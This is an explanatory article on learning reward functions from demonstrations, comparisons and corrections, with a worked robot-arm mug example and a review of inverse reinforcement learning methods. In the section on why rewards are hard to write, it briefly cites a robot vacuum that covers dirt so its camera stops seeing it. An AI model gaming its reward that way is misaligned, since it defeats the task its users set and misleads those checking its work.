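# Learning reward functions for Markov decision processes from user feedback

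## What is a reward function, and what kinds of feedback can reveal it?

In reward learning, a part of machine learning and robotics, a machine tries to work out what a person wants it to do from the person's behaviour or judgements, instead of being given an objective that an engineer wrote in advance. The person might show the machine how to do a task, say which of two attempts was better, or step in and change an attempt. The machine uses this feedback to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and then looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

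Most of what follows uses one example. A robot arm has to carry a full mug of coffee from one end of a table to the other, with an open laptop in between.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It has a set of states (here the arm's joint angles, the mug's tilt and the laptop's position), a set of actions (the small joint movements available at each time step), and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states and a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state or each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

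A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a short task such as moving a mug, γ can be 1, so that all rewards count equally. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

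Most work on robot arms assumes a linear reward, R(s) = θ · φ(s). The features φ are measured properties such as tilt or distance to a laptop, and the weights θ set how much each one matters. A trajectory's undiscounted return is then the dot product of the weights and the features summed along it, so learning the reward only requires learning a few weights.

A learner can try to learn the reward function R itself. With R and a model of the transitions, it can make a new plan when the table changes. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe the practical benefit in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. After a person corrects a robot arm to move closer to one table, the arm will also move closer to a second table.

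A learner can also aim at a score function, which assigns a number to a whole trajectory in a given context. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) writes it as s(x, y), where x describes the task and its surroundings and y is the trajectory. A return is one kind of score, but a score need not be a sum of per-step rewards. For example, one of the paper's features is the largest deviation in the carried object's orientation anywhere along the path. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug and the user judges the trajectory by the mug's worst tilt. Tipping the mug to 50 degrees once lowers the score sharply, but tipping it to 50 degrees again doesn't lower it further, because the worst tilt hasn't changed. A sum of rewards that depend only on the current tilt can't reproduce this, since it penalizes both tips equally. Adding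 "worst tilt so far" to the state would make a per-step reward work, but somebody has to know to add it.

The last possible target is a policy. A good policy is enough to move the mug, but we can't infer from it how bad a detour is, or what to do when a second laptop appears. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) divides the field similarly and classifies *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) as a method that learns a policy directly.

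### Why people do not simply write the reward down

Wirth and colleagues list four difficulties in designing a reward function. An agent may collect the reward without doing the task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers the dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. A reward often has to guide the agent as well as define the goal, and these two purposes conflict. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient, deserve an infinite penalty, which the standard algorithms cannot handle. Finally, somebody has to set trade-offs that few people have ever quantified, such as how many centimetres of detour a robot should take to spend one less moment over a laptop.

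So engineers guess at a reward function and adjust it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they chose their rewards, all by trial and error. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe reward design as still largely restricted to experts, who mostly use trial and error.

Experts also struggle to set reward weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Five saw only the returns their weights gave to pairs of example landings. They made about 50 adjustments each, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The standard error was also 20 points, which with five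 people almost certainly means that one reward nearly always worked and the other four nearly always failed. The other six practitioners also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences. They made about 44 adjustments each, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. With groups this small, the gap between them is only a rough estimate, but the failure of most of the unaided experts is harder to dismiss.

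Adjusting the weights cannot fix a badly chosen feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a kitchen robot whose stove feature measured the distance from the gripper to the centre of the cooktop. Because stoves are wide, the gripper could pass close to the edge while the feature still indicated a comfortable distance. It is easy to make the same mistake with a laptop.

Jain and colleagues tested a planner with hand-coded preferences at a simulated grocery checkout. It averaged 0.57 on a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. On tasks such as moving a knife near a person, it scored 0.31, compared with 0.30 for a planner with no preferences. Spending more time on the rules might have improved the results, but rules like "do not carry heavy things over fragile things" are awkward to state for every object in a shop.

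### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) distinguishes demonstrations, corrections and preferences by what the person physically does. The person gives a demonstration by guiding the robot's arm through the whole task, and a correction by pushing, pulling or twisting the arm to fix part of its motion. They give a preference by watching and ranking trajectories. A preference between two trajectories is a comparison.

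To see what a robot can infer from each, take three routes for the mug, all of which keep it level.

| Route | Length | Time steps within 10 cm of the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60 cm | 4 |
| Near | 78 cm | 1 |
| Wide | 98 cm | 0 |

Let the reward subtract *a* for every centimetre of travel and *b* for every time step close to the laptop, with both positive. The robot does not know the ratio of *b* to *a*. (Only the ratio matters, since doubling both changes no ranking.)

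Suppose the user demonstrates the near route. If that is the best of the three, it beats the straight route, so *b* > 6*a*, and it beats the wide route, so *b* < 20*a*. One demonstration therefore gives the robot both a lower and an upper bound on *b* relative to *a*. The robot can also infer that the user does not want the mug tilted, because the user could have tilted it and did not.

If the user compares the straight route with the near one and picks the near one, the robot learns a lower bound on *b*, *b* > 6*a*, but no upper bound, because a user whose favourite is the wide route would give the same answer. The robot also learns nothing about tilt, because both routes were level.

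Finally, the robot might set off along the straight route and the user might push its arm outwards until it follows the near one. If the robot assumes only that the push improves on what it was doing, it learns the lower bound again. If it assumes that the push was the best the user could have given, it learns the upper bound too. What the robot can conclude from the same movement therefore depends on what it assumes about the user.

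*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts all this into one scheme by treating feedback as a choice. The information in a choice depends on which options the user passed over. A comparison is a choice between two displayed options, while a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, which is why it carries so much information. That larger set isn't displayed, however, so the learner may be wrong about what it contains. For example, if the user could not physically swing the arm wide enough for the wide route, the ceiling of 20*a* is an error.

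Each kind of feedback leaves out some information about the reward. Demonstrations, for example, don't show the reason for a movement. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a mug, a laptop and a person to show that one curved path is consistent with avoiding the laptop, staying near the person, both, or just liking curves. More demonstrations don't always resolve the ambiguity. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine a user who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations look the same whether the user doesn't care about the laptop or cares but was busy with the cup.

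Comparisons are easy to give, but Hwang and colleagues note that each one contains at most one bit of information. Their simulated users could want, want to avoid or ignore each of five features, which makes 242 distinct preferences. Identifying one takes at least eight comparisons, even if every question halves the remaining candidates and the user makes no mistakes. In practice, learning a single reward function often takes thousands of comparisons. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that a verdict of "better overall" also hides the reasons for it, because it combines several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and damage, into one label.

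Corrections can have side effects that the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop may well tilt the mug it is holding, and a robot that treats the whole change as intended will learn that tilting is good. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They address it by updating only the one feature that best matches the correction, which works as long as the person meant to fix one thing at a time.

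### Why demonstrating is hard on an arm with many joints

Demonstrations carry the most information in principle, but other kinds of feedback are useful because demonstrations are hard to give on a robot arm. Six numbers specify the mug's position and angle, but each arm of a robot like Baxter, which Jain and colleagues used, has seven joints. The arm can therefore hold the mug in the same place and at the same angle in a range of postures, some of them contorted. A demonstrator has to supply the full posture at every time step, consistently in space and time, not just the path of the hand.

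In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007) demonstrated movements to a small humanoid by standing behind it and moving both its arms at once. They used 11 of its 25 joints and held the legs still, and they concede that a person cannot steer two arms and two legs together. Jain and colleagues compare the situation to using a search engine, where people can easily say which of the listed results is better but find it hard to name the best web page for a query.

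### How good does the user have to be?

A user model is an assumed rule that links what the user wants to the feedback they give. Three such models recur in this literature.

The strictest assumption is that the user acts optimally. The demonstrated trajectory then has at least as high a return as every other possible trajectory, and the learner looks for rewards that make this true. The lower and upper bounds on *b* came from this assumption, which a single careless demonstration can violate.

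A softer model, usually the Boltzmann model, assumes that the user aims for the best trajectory but makes random errors. The probability of choosing a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × return), so the user chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfection as β grows. With β = 1, a user comparing two trajectories picks the better one 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Mistakes are therefore most common when the returns are close. The model still makes the best trajectory the most likely choice, so it fits random errors better than consistent ones, such as always stopping a push too early because the arm is heavy. Merker and colleagues relax the model by giving each feature its own β. This also makes their puzzle about the laptop precise, because only the product of a feature's β and its weight affects behaviour, and that product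 is zero whether the user is indifferent to the feature or inattentive to it.

The least demanding assumption is that the user can recognise an improvement. If the robot proposes y, the user can supply or point to some ȳ with a higher score, but ȳ need not be the best option or even a good one. Recent work on corrections has moved toward this assumption. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people and treated each corrected motion only as preferable to the motion it replaced. This approach was particularly effective at inferring the person's goal.

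### The claim by Jain and colleagues

Jain and colleagues designed their method for this least demanding user. In this setting, which they call coactive learning, the robot proposes a trajectory, the user answers with a somewhat better one, and the robot adjusts its score function. In their 2013 paper, they describe Wilson's earlier method as one that "leverages user feedback to learn rewards of a Markov decision process". They say their own method improves on both Wilson's and Calinon's because it "models sub-optimality in user feedback" and converges in theory to the user's hidden score function.

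The journal version, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2015), keeps the convergence claim and the description of Wilson's work almost unchanged, but it changes the wording of the advance to "we model user as a utility maximizing agent". The change is odd because a utility maximiser ordinarily picks the best option available, which is nearly the opposite of a user whose feedback is sub-optimal. The two wordings agree only if "utility maximizing" means that the user has a hidden score and tends to move the robot towards higher values of it.

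The description of the earlier work also looks doubtful. Wilson and colleagues state their goal as finding a "latent target policy", and their learner never observes a reward. Calinon and colleagues derive an imitation metric, which measures how far a reproduced motion departs from the demonstrated one and is not the reward of an MDP. The claim also overstates the contrast between users, because Wilson and colleagues too start from a person who can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Testing the claim therefore requires examining what the two earlier methods compute and what they assume about the user, and then whether the promised convergence holds with feedback from real people.

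## How good must a demonstrator be for a reward to be inferred?

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The first methods needed a flawless demonstrator. Other researchers had already spent nearly a decade relaxing that requirement when Jain and colleagues presented the use of sub-optimal feedback as their advance in 2013. Their claim is hard to judge without knowing how much progress the earlier work had made.

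To compare the methods, suppose a user demonstrates the mug task ten times. The reward again subtracts *a* for every centimetre of travel and *b* for every time step close to the laptop. The user takes the near route eight times, the straight route once because they are in a hurry, and the wide route once because they feel nervous.

### An optimal policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator's policy π is optimal and describe every reward function that would make it so. If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator collects the current state's reward whatever they do next, so only the future matters. The policy is then optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every other action a′,

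Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s, a′, s′) V(s′),

where both sums run over the next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under π. For a fixed policy, V is a linear function of the rewards. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard linear program can solve them all together.

Many rewards make the demonstrator's policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell choose the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) point out in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* that this method needs a good estimate of the whole policy, which is hard to get when the demonstrator rarely visits some states. The method also fails in MDPs where two actions are equally good everywhere, because there is no gap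 to maximise.

The optimality assumption fails on the ten mug demonstrations. As before, the near route is optimal only if *b* is between 6*a* and 20*a*, but the straight route requires *b* to be at most 6*a*, and the wide route requires it to be at least 20*a*. Only *a* = *b* = 0 satisfies all three conditions, so two odd demonstrations out of ten are enough to make the inferred reward the same for every route.

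### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can perform well without finding the right reward. They assume a reward that is linear in known features, so a trajectory τ affects the return only through its feature totals f(τ), such as its length and its number of time steps near the laptop. Let f̃ be the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The learner looks for a policy whose expected totals are the same:

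Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃.

If the learner's average feature totals match the demonstrator's, f̃, then both have an average return of θ · f̃ under the true weights θ. This holds for any θ, so the learner doesn't need to know the true weights. If the totals match only approximately, the returns do too.

The demonstrator no longer has to be optimal, but the robot is only guaranteed to do about as well as the demonstrator. The ten mug demonstrations average 78.2 cm and 1.2 time steps near the laptop. Only three routes are available, so the only mixture with those averages is 80% near, 10% straight and 10% wide. A robot that matched them would repeat the user's lapses exactly as often as the user did.

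A real table offers thousands of routes, and many mixtures of them have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching doesn't specify which mixture to choose.

### Winning by a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, went back to looking for weights that favour the demonstration, but required it to win clearly. For every alternative τ,

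θ · f(demonstration) + ξ ≥ θ · f(τ) + L(τ).

The loss L(τ) grows with the difference between τ and the demonstration, so the demonstration must beat a very different trajectory by a larger margin. The slack ξ lets a demonstration fall short of its margin, and the learner minimises the squared size of the weights plus a penalty on the total slack. Zero weights now incur this penalty because they leave no margin.

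Suppose the robot sees only the near route, and L is 1 for both alternatives. The smallest weights that satisfy the margins are *a* ≈ 0.095 and *b* ≈ 0.905, so *b* = 9.5*a*. The optimality assumption allowed any *b* from 6*a* to 20*a*. If slack is penalized heavily enough, adding the other demonstrations doesn't change this answer, because the slack absorbs the two odd ones.

That makes the method look robust, but it also throws information away. With a linear penalty on slack, a user who takes the near route six times and the straight route four times produces the same weights as a user who splits nine to one. Ziebart and colleagues criticise the method for a related reason. It has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else, which happens often with imperfect demonstrators. It also happens when the planner's model of the world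 leaves out something the demonstrator was reacting to. (Jain and colleagues later used an online version of maximum margin planning as a baseline for their own method.)

### Putting a probability on mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

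P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)),

where β expresses how much confidence the learner has in the demonstrator. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each candidate reward function:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the observed state-action pairs. The answer is a distribution over rewards, which is useful when the demonstrations really are ambiguous. In one of their examples, an action leads at random to one of three states, and the demonstrator keeps taking it. Any of the three could be the one worth reaching. A robot that has to act anyway can plan with the average reward under the distribution, which Ramachandran and Amir prove minimises its expected loss. The prior P(R) also does the job of Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule. With a prior that favours rewards near zero and a fully known optimal policy, the most probable reward is the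 one their algorithm returns.

The demonstrator may make mistakes, but must be trying to maximise reward, not exploring, and must follow one policy throughout. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect simulated demonstrators. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the method estimated the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and found better policies. The second result is mildly encouraging because short-sightedness isn't the kind of random error that the formula describes, but the demonstrator's planning range was only slightly too short.

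Ziebart and colleagues apply the same idea to whole trajectories. They keep Abbeel and Ng's matching condition and choose, from all the distributions that satisfy it, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least beyond what the data require. For deterministic MDPs, that distribution is the Boltzmann model of trajectories:

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With random transitions, they use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

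The probability of a demonstration depends on whether the model scores actions or trajectories. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first step, a model that scores trajectories gives each route a probability of one third. A model that scores actions splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under the action model, a route's probability therefore depends on where the routes fork, and the best policy may not be the most probable one.

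### The maximum entropy gradient

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

ℓ(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the sum of f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) over all trajectories, divided by Z(θ). But exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ) is just P(τ | θ), so this is the average of the feature totals under the model. The gradient is therefore

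∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ),

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the user spends less time near the laptop than the model predicts, the learner raises the cost of being there. It stops when the two averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition again, but now with a specific set of weights attached.

For the ten mug demonstrations, the fit gives *a* ≈ 0.198 and *b* ≈ 1.88. The ratio *b*/*a* is again 9.5, because the user took the straight and wide routes equally often. The size of the weights now also reflects how often the user chose each route. The near route's return is higher than each of the others by 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8, because the user chose it eight times as often. A robot that plans with these weights takes the near route every time, so it doesn't repeat the user's lapses.

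Suppose there are two trajectories, with returns of 1 and 0. The model gives the better one a probability of e^β / (e^β + 1), where β is the rationality parameter. This probability increases with β.

| β | Probability of the better trajectory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

The learner has to use this table in reverse, inferring β and the return gap from how often the user picks the better trajectory, but that frequency determines only their product. A user who picks the better trajectory 88% of the time might have β = 2 and a return gap of 1, or β = 1 and a gap of 2. Ziebart and colleagues avoid having to separate the two by leaving β out, which amounts to multiplying the reward weights by it.

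Suppose a single feature equals 1 on the better trajectory and 0 on the other, and its weight starts at 1. If the user picks the better trajectory eight times in ten, the feature's average is 0.80 in the demonstrations and 0.73 under the model. The gradient is 0.07, so the weight rises until the averages agree, at 1.39. If the user picks the better trajectory every time, the averages never agree and the weight grows without limit. In practice a penalty on large weights stops the growth, but the penalty then determines the final weight. A flawless demonstrator shows which trajectory is better but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, while suitably random behaviour can, given enough variety in the tasks.

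Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road segment by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, trained on a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403. Their model's predicted route covered at least 90% of the real one on 53.0% of trips. The figure was 50.8% for the best version of the action-based model, 46.6% for maximum margin planning, and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route.

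This is good evidence that the model fits the behavior of real, inconsistent people better than the models it was compared with. It is weaker evidence that the model infers their rewards correctly, because the drivers' true rewards are unknown. A driver who avoids a road out of habit looks the same in the data as one who avoids it out of dislike.

### Demonstrations that are only locally good

Computing Z(θ) means accounting for every trajectory, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. That is manageable on a road map but hopeless for an arm with seven joints. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, look only at trajectories close to the demonstration. They approximate the return there by a quadratic, which turns the Boltzmann model into a bell curve with a known formula:

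log P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

Here g is the slope of the return as the actions change, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and d is the number of action variables. The first term is zero if the demonstration is on a peak and negative if it is beside one. The second term favours steep peaks. The learner therefore looks for a reward under which small changes to the demonstration would noticeably lower its return.

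Suppose the return depends only on the mug's clearance u from the laptop, as −½k(u − c)². If the user passes at 10, 12 and 14 cm, the best fit has its peak c at 12 cm and a steepness k of 0.375, which is 1 divided by the variance of the three clearances. If the user kept exactly the same distance every time, the fitted peak would be much steeper, and the robot would infer that clearance mattered a great deal to them.

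With Levine and Koltun's local method, a demonstration only has to be good compared with nearby trajectories. They give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route overall. Similarly, a user moving a mug around a laptop might always go left because they are standing on that side, even though going right would be shorter. A method that considers all trajectories may wrongly infer that the user dislikes something on the right. The local method ignores the choice of side, so it avoids this error, but it also misses any real reason to avoid the right, such as another person. The method also requires deterministic dynamics and a twice-differentiable return.

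### Can the robot outperform its teacher?

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the decision-theory problem of finding out which outcomes somebody prefers and by how much. Their model has a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function, a prior over the policies an agent might follow. In the version they tested, the agent chooses actions by the same exponential rule as Ramachandran and Amir's, but the learner estimates β along with the reward. They claim that this determines an agent's preferences accurately even when its behaviour is sub-optimal.

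The experiments used random MDPs and random mazes, with simulated demonstrators of varying β, and averaged results over 100 runs. The main algorithm's policies consistently outperformed the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The earlier methods tested, including Ng and Russell's and Ramachandran and Amir's, generally did no better than the demonstrator and were sometimes much worse.

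A robot can learn to do a task better than the simulated demonstrator that is its only example, because the demonstrator's mistakes are independent random slips around a correct ranking of the actions. With enough data, the slips average out, and the robot learns the ranking and picks the top action every time.

The result depends on favourable conditions. The learner knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and the demonstrator keeps to one policy and errs exactly as the model assumes. The true rewards came from the same family of distributions that the learner used as its prior. "Accurately" here refers to how little value the resulting policy lost under the true reward, rather than how close the inferred reward was to it. No human demonstrators took part. A person's mistakes may well be consistent, and consistent mistakes don't average out. If a stiff joint makes the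 user swing the arm wide every time, the method will infer a reward that favours wide routes.

Models of sub-optimal users existed before 2013, but these probabilistic models all assumed that the demonstrator's most likely choice was the best action or trajectory, or at least the best one nearby. Jain and colleagues dropped that assumption too.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

The exponential model remains in use. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, describe its current form as fitting a reward function and a matching "soft" value function that together make the observed actions as likely as possible. They contribute a simpler way to do the fitting. The assumption about the demonstrator is essentially unchanged. Merker and colleagues change it by letting attention vary between features, but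 a user's attention to each feature remains constant throughout a demonstration.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is fixed. One example is a person who watches films of many genres before finding out that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats the early choices as settled taste will misjudge what they like. The paper proves sharply different results for two kinds of learner.

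The first person is a "no-regret" learner. Over T choices, they miss at most f(T) in total reward compared with always taking the best action, and their average loss, at most f(T)/T, shrinks to zero as T grows. The definition doesn't restrict how they learn. An observer can learn this person's best action simply by assuming that their most recent action is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most f(T) + 1.

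In general, the observer cannot learn anything more. In the proof, a person takes the first action every time. That action may be worth 1 and the others 0, or all the actions may be equally good. The person behaves the same way in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

The second person chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), and their estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough that the total error grows more slowly than T. This person keeps taking inferior actions now and then, and how often they take each one reveals its value. The observer counts the share p(x) of choices that went to each action x and sets

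R(x) = (1/β)(log p(x) − average log p) + constant.

The constant fixes the sum of the rewards, which choices can't reveal because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. If the person's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error goes to zero.

Early mistakes affect the observer's estimate less as the person makes more choices. In the example of two trajectories with returns of 1 and 0, suppose β is 1 and the person chooses at random for the first 100 rounds, before they know the true values. After 1,000 rounds they have picked the better trajectory about 70.8% of the time, and the observer estimates the gap in return as 0.89. After 10,000 rounds the estimate is 0.99.

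The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β, and it is much weaker when some action is very rare, because the error bound divides by the smallest action probability. In tasks with several states, the method recovers the long-run values Q* rather than the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the exponential rule is an odd model of human limitations, since following it perfectly requires knowing the exact value of every action.

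A user practising with a robot arm usually knows what they want from the start and gets better at moving the arm, which amounts to a rising β. If their skill levels off soon enough, at a known β, the counting method still works. If practice makes them nearly perfect, only the no-regret result helps, and the robot can infer the best route but not how much worse the others are.

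## What did Calinon, Guenter and Billard infer from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning explains a demonstration by the reward that the user was pursuing. Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007) worked in the broader field of programming by demonstration, which covers any way of transferring a skill to a machine by showing it what to do. Calinon (2019), in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, distinguishes two broad strategies, copying the demonstrated actions and extracting the objective behind them. The 2007 method falls somewhere in between, because the robot minimises a cost, but that cost measures how far its movement departs from an average of the demonstrations.

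The robot needs a cost function because it can't copy everything in the demonstrations at once when the scene changes. In Calinon and colleagues' example, the robot picks up a ball, which starts in a different place each time, and drops it into a basket that stays put. The hand has to be in the right place relative to the ball to grasp it, and in the right place in the room to drop it. Earlier systems selected one such constraint at a time from a predefined list. Calinon and colleagues wanted the robot to work out from the demonstrations how much each constraint matters at each moment.

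### From guided movements to an average path

The user first guides the robot's arms through the task while the motors are slack. The robot records its joint angles 1,000 times a second. The software reduces each demonstration to 100 time steps and describes the movement by nine joint angles and the positions of both hands, measured both in the room and relative to the object. It also records whether each hand is open or closed. The two sets of hand positions contain overlapping information, since subtracting the object's starting position from a hand's position in the room gives its position relative to the object. Calinon and colleagues include both sets so that the robot needs fewer demonstrations to find out what matters.

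Calinon and colleagues then compress each description with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They keep enough of these directions to cover 98% of the variance. In their chess task, this reduces the nine joint angles to four numbers. The compression also restricts what the robot can do later. If the user only moves an object within a plane, the compressed description has no direction leading out of that plane, and the robot can't deal with an object that starts above it.

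People don't repeat a movement at the same speed, so a procedure called dynamic time warping stretches and squeezes the recordings until the matching parts line up. Otherwise, differences in timing would look like differences in position. If the hand moves 1 cm per time step and one demonstration runs three steps late, the recordings would show 3 cm of variation unrelated to where the user wanted the hand to go.

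The robot then fits a Gaussian mixture model to each description. Each Gaussian is an elliptical cloud that covers one stretch of the movement, with time as one of its dimensions. Extra Gaussians can always improve the fit, so Calinon and colleagues choose their number with the Bayesian information criterion, which picks the model with the lowest value of

−L + (p/2) log N.

Here L is the log-likelihood of the data, p is the number of parameters and N is the number of data points. The chess task had seven demonstrations of 100 steps each, so N is 700. With four joint dimensions plus time, one more Gaussian adds 21 parameters, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 69 to be worth including. Each description in the three tasks used four to seven Gaussians.

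Gaussian mixture regression turns this model back into a path. For a single coordinate, suppose Gaussian k has its centre at time tₖ and position μₖ, with variance τₖ in time, variance σₖ² in position, and covariance cₖ between the two. At time t it predicts a position and a variance:

mₖ = μₖ + (cₖ/τₖ)(t − tₖ), vₖ = σₖ² − cₖ²/τₖ.

The subtraction in vₖ removes the spread caused by the hand moving along its path and leaves the spread caused by differences between demonstrations. At each moment, the robot combines the Gaussians' predictions, giving more weight to the Gaussians that are more likely then. This produces a smooth average path and a covariance at every moment, which is smaller where the demonstrations agree.

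### The imitation metric

Calinon and colleagues score a candidate posture at each moment with the imitation metric

H = (θ − θ̂)ᵀ W_θ (θ − θ̂) + (x − x̂)ᵀ W_x (x − x̂) + (y − ŷ)ᵀ W_y (y − ŷ),

where θ stands for the joint angles, x for the hand positions in the room and y for the hand positions relative to the object. The hats mark the average path. Each weight matrix W is the inverse of the covariance at that moment. This is the central idea of the method: whatever varied little across the demonstrations counts as important, and whatever varied a lot counts as optional.

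Suppose the user shows the robot how to grasp the coffee mug and puts the mug in a different place each time. At the moment of the grasp, the hand's position along the table averages 10 cm, with a variance of 4, because the mug kept moving. The hand's position relative to the mug has a variance of only 0.25. The mug is now further along the table, and grasping it in the demonstrated way would put the hand at 18 cm. Ignoring the joint angles,

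H = (x − 10)²/4 + (x − 18)²/0.25.

The weights are 0.25 and 4, so the minimum is at (0.25 × 10 + 4 × 18)/4.25 ≈ 17.5 cm. The robot has learned to follow the mug instead of returning to the same spot on the table.

It still stops about half a centimetre short, though. With these weights, the error is always 1/17 of the distance from the old average position to the new target, so it grows as the mug moves away from where the user demonstrated.

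### From the metric to a movement

The robot can't choose its joint angles and hand positions separately, because the joints determine where the hands are. A matrix called the Jacobian, J, converts small joint movements into small hand movements, so a joint movement Δθ shifts the hand by Δx = JΔθ. If the object is at rest, the hand's position relative to it shifts by the same amount. Minimising H under these constraints gives an exact formula. Leaving out the compression, it is

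Δθ = (W_θ + JᵀW_xJ + JᵀW_yJ)⁻¹ (W_θ d_θ + JᵀW_x d_x + JᵀW_y d_y),

where each d is the gap between the average path at this time step and the robot's position at the previous one. The robot takes the step, recalculates J and repeats.

Several postures can put the hand in the same place, so the joint angles still matter. Calinon and colleagues found that keeping the demonstrated angles in the cost function made the movements look more natural.

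### Chess, a bucket and a lump of sugar

Calinon and colleagues taught three tasks to a HOAP-2, a small humanoid robot made by Fujitsu. An expert user demonstrated each task four to seven times. The researchers then moved the object and had the robot try again.

In the chess task, the robot grasped the white queen and moved it two squares forward. In the bucket task, it picked up a bucket with both hands and carried it to a fixed place. The learned covariances make sense for the bucket task, since the hands' positions relative to the bucket varied little between time steps 30 and 50, when the robot was grasping and holding it. Their positions in the room varied little at the end, when the robot put the bucket down.

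In the sugar task, the robot brought a lump of sugar to its mouth. The user taught it to use its right hand for sugar on the far right of a box and its left hand for sugar on the far left. For a new position, the robot calculated H for both hands and used the one with the lower value. It switched hands at its own midline, which nobody had programmed. Comparing hands this way is a little risky, because sloppier demonstrations with one hand would increase the covariance, shrink the weights and lower H, so the robot would use that hand more often.

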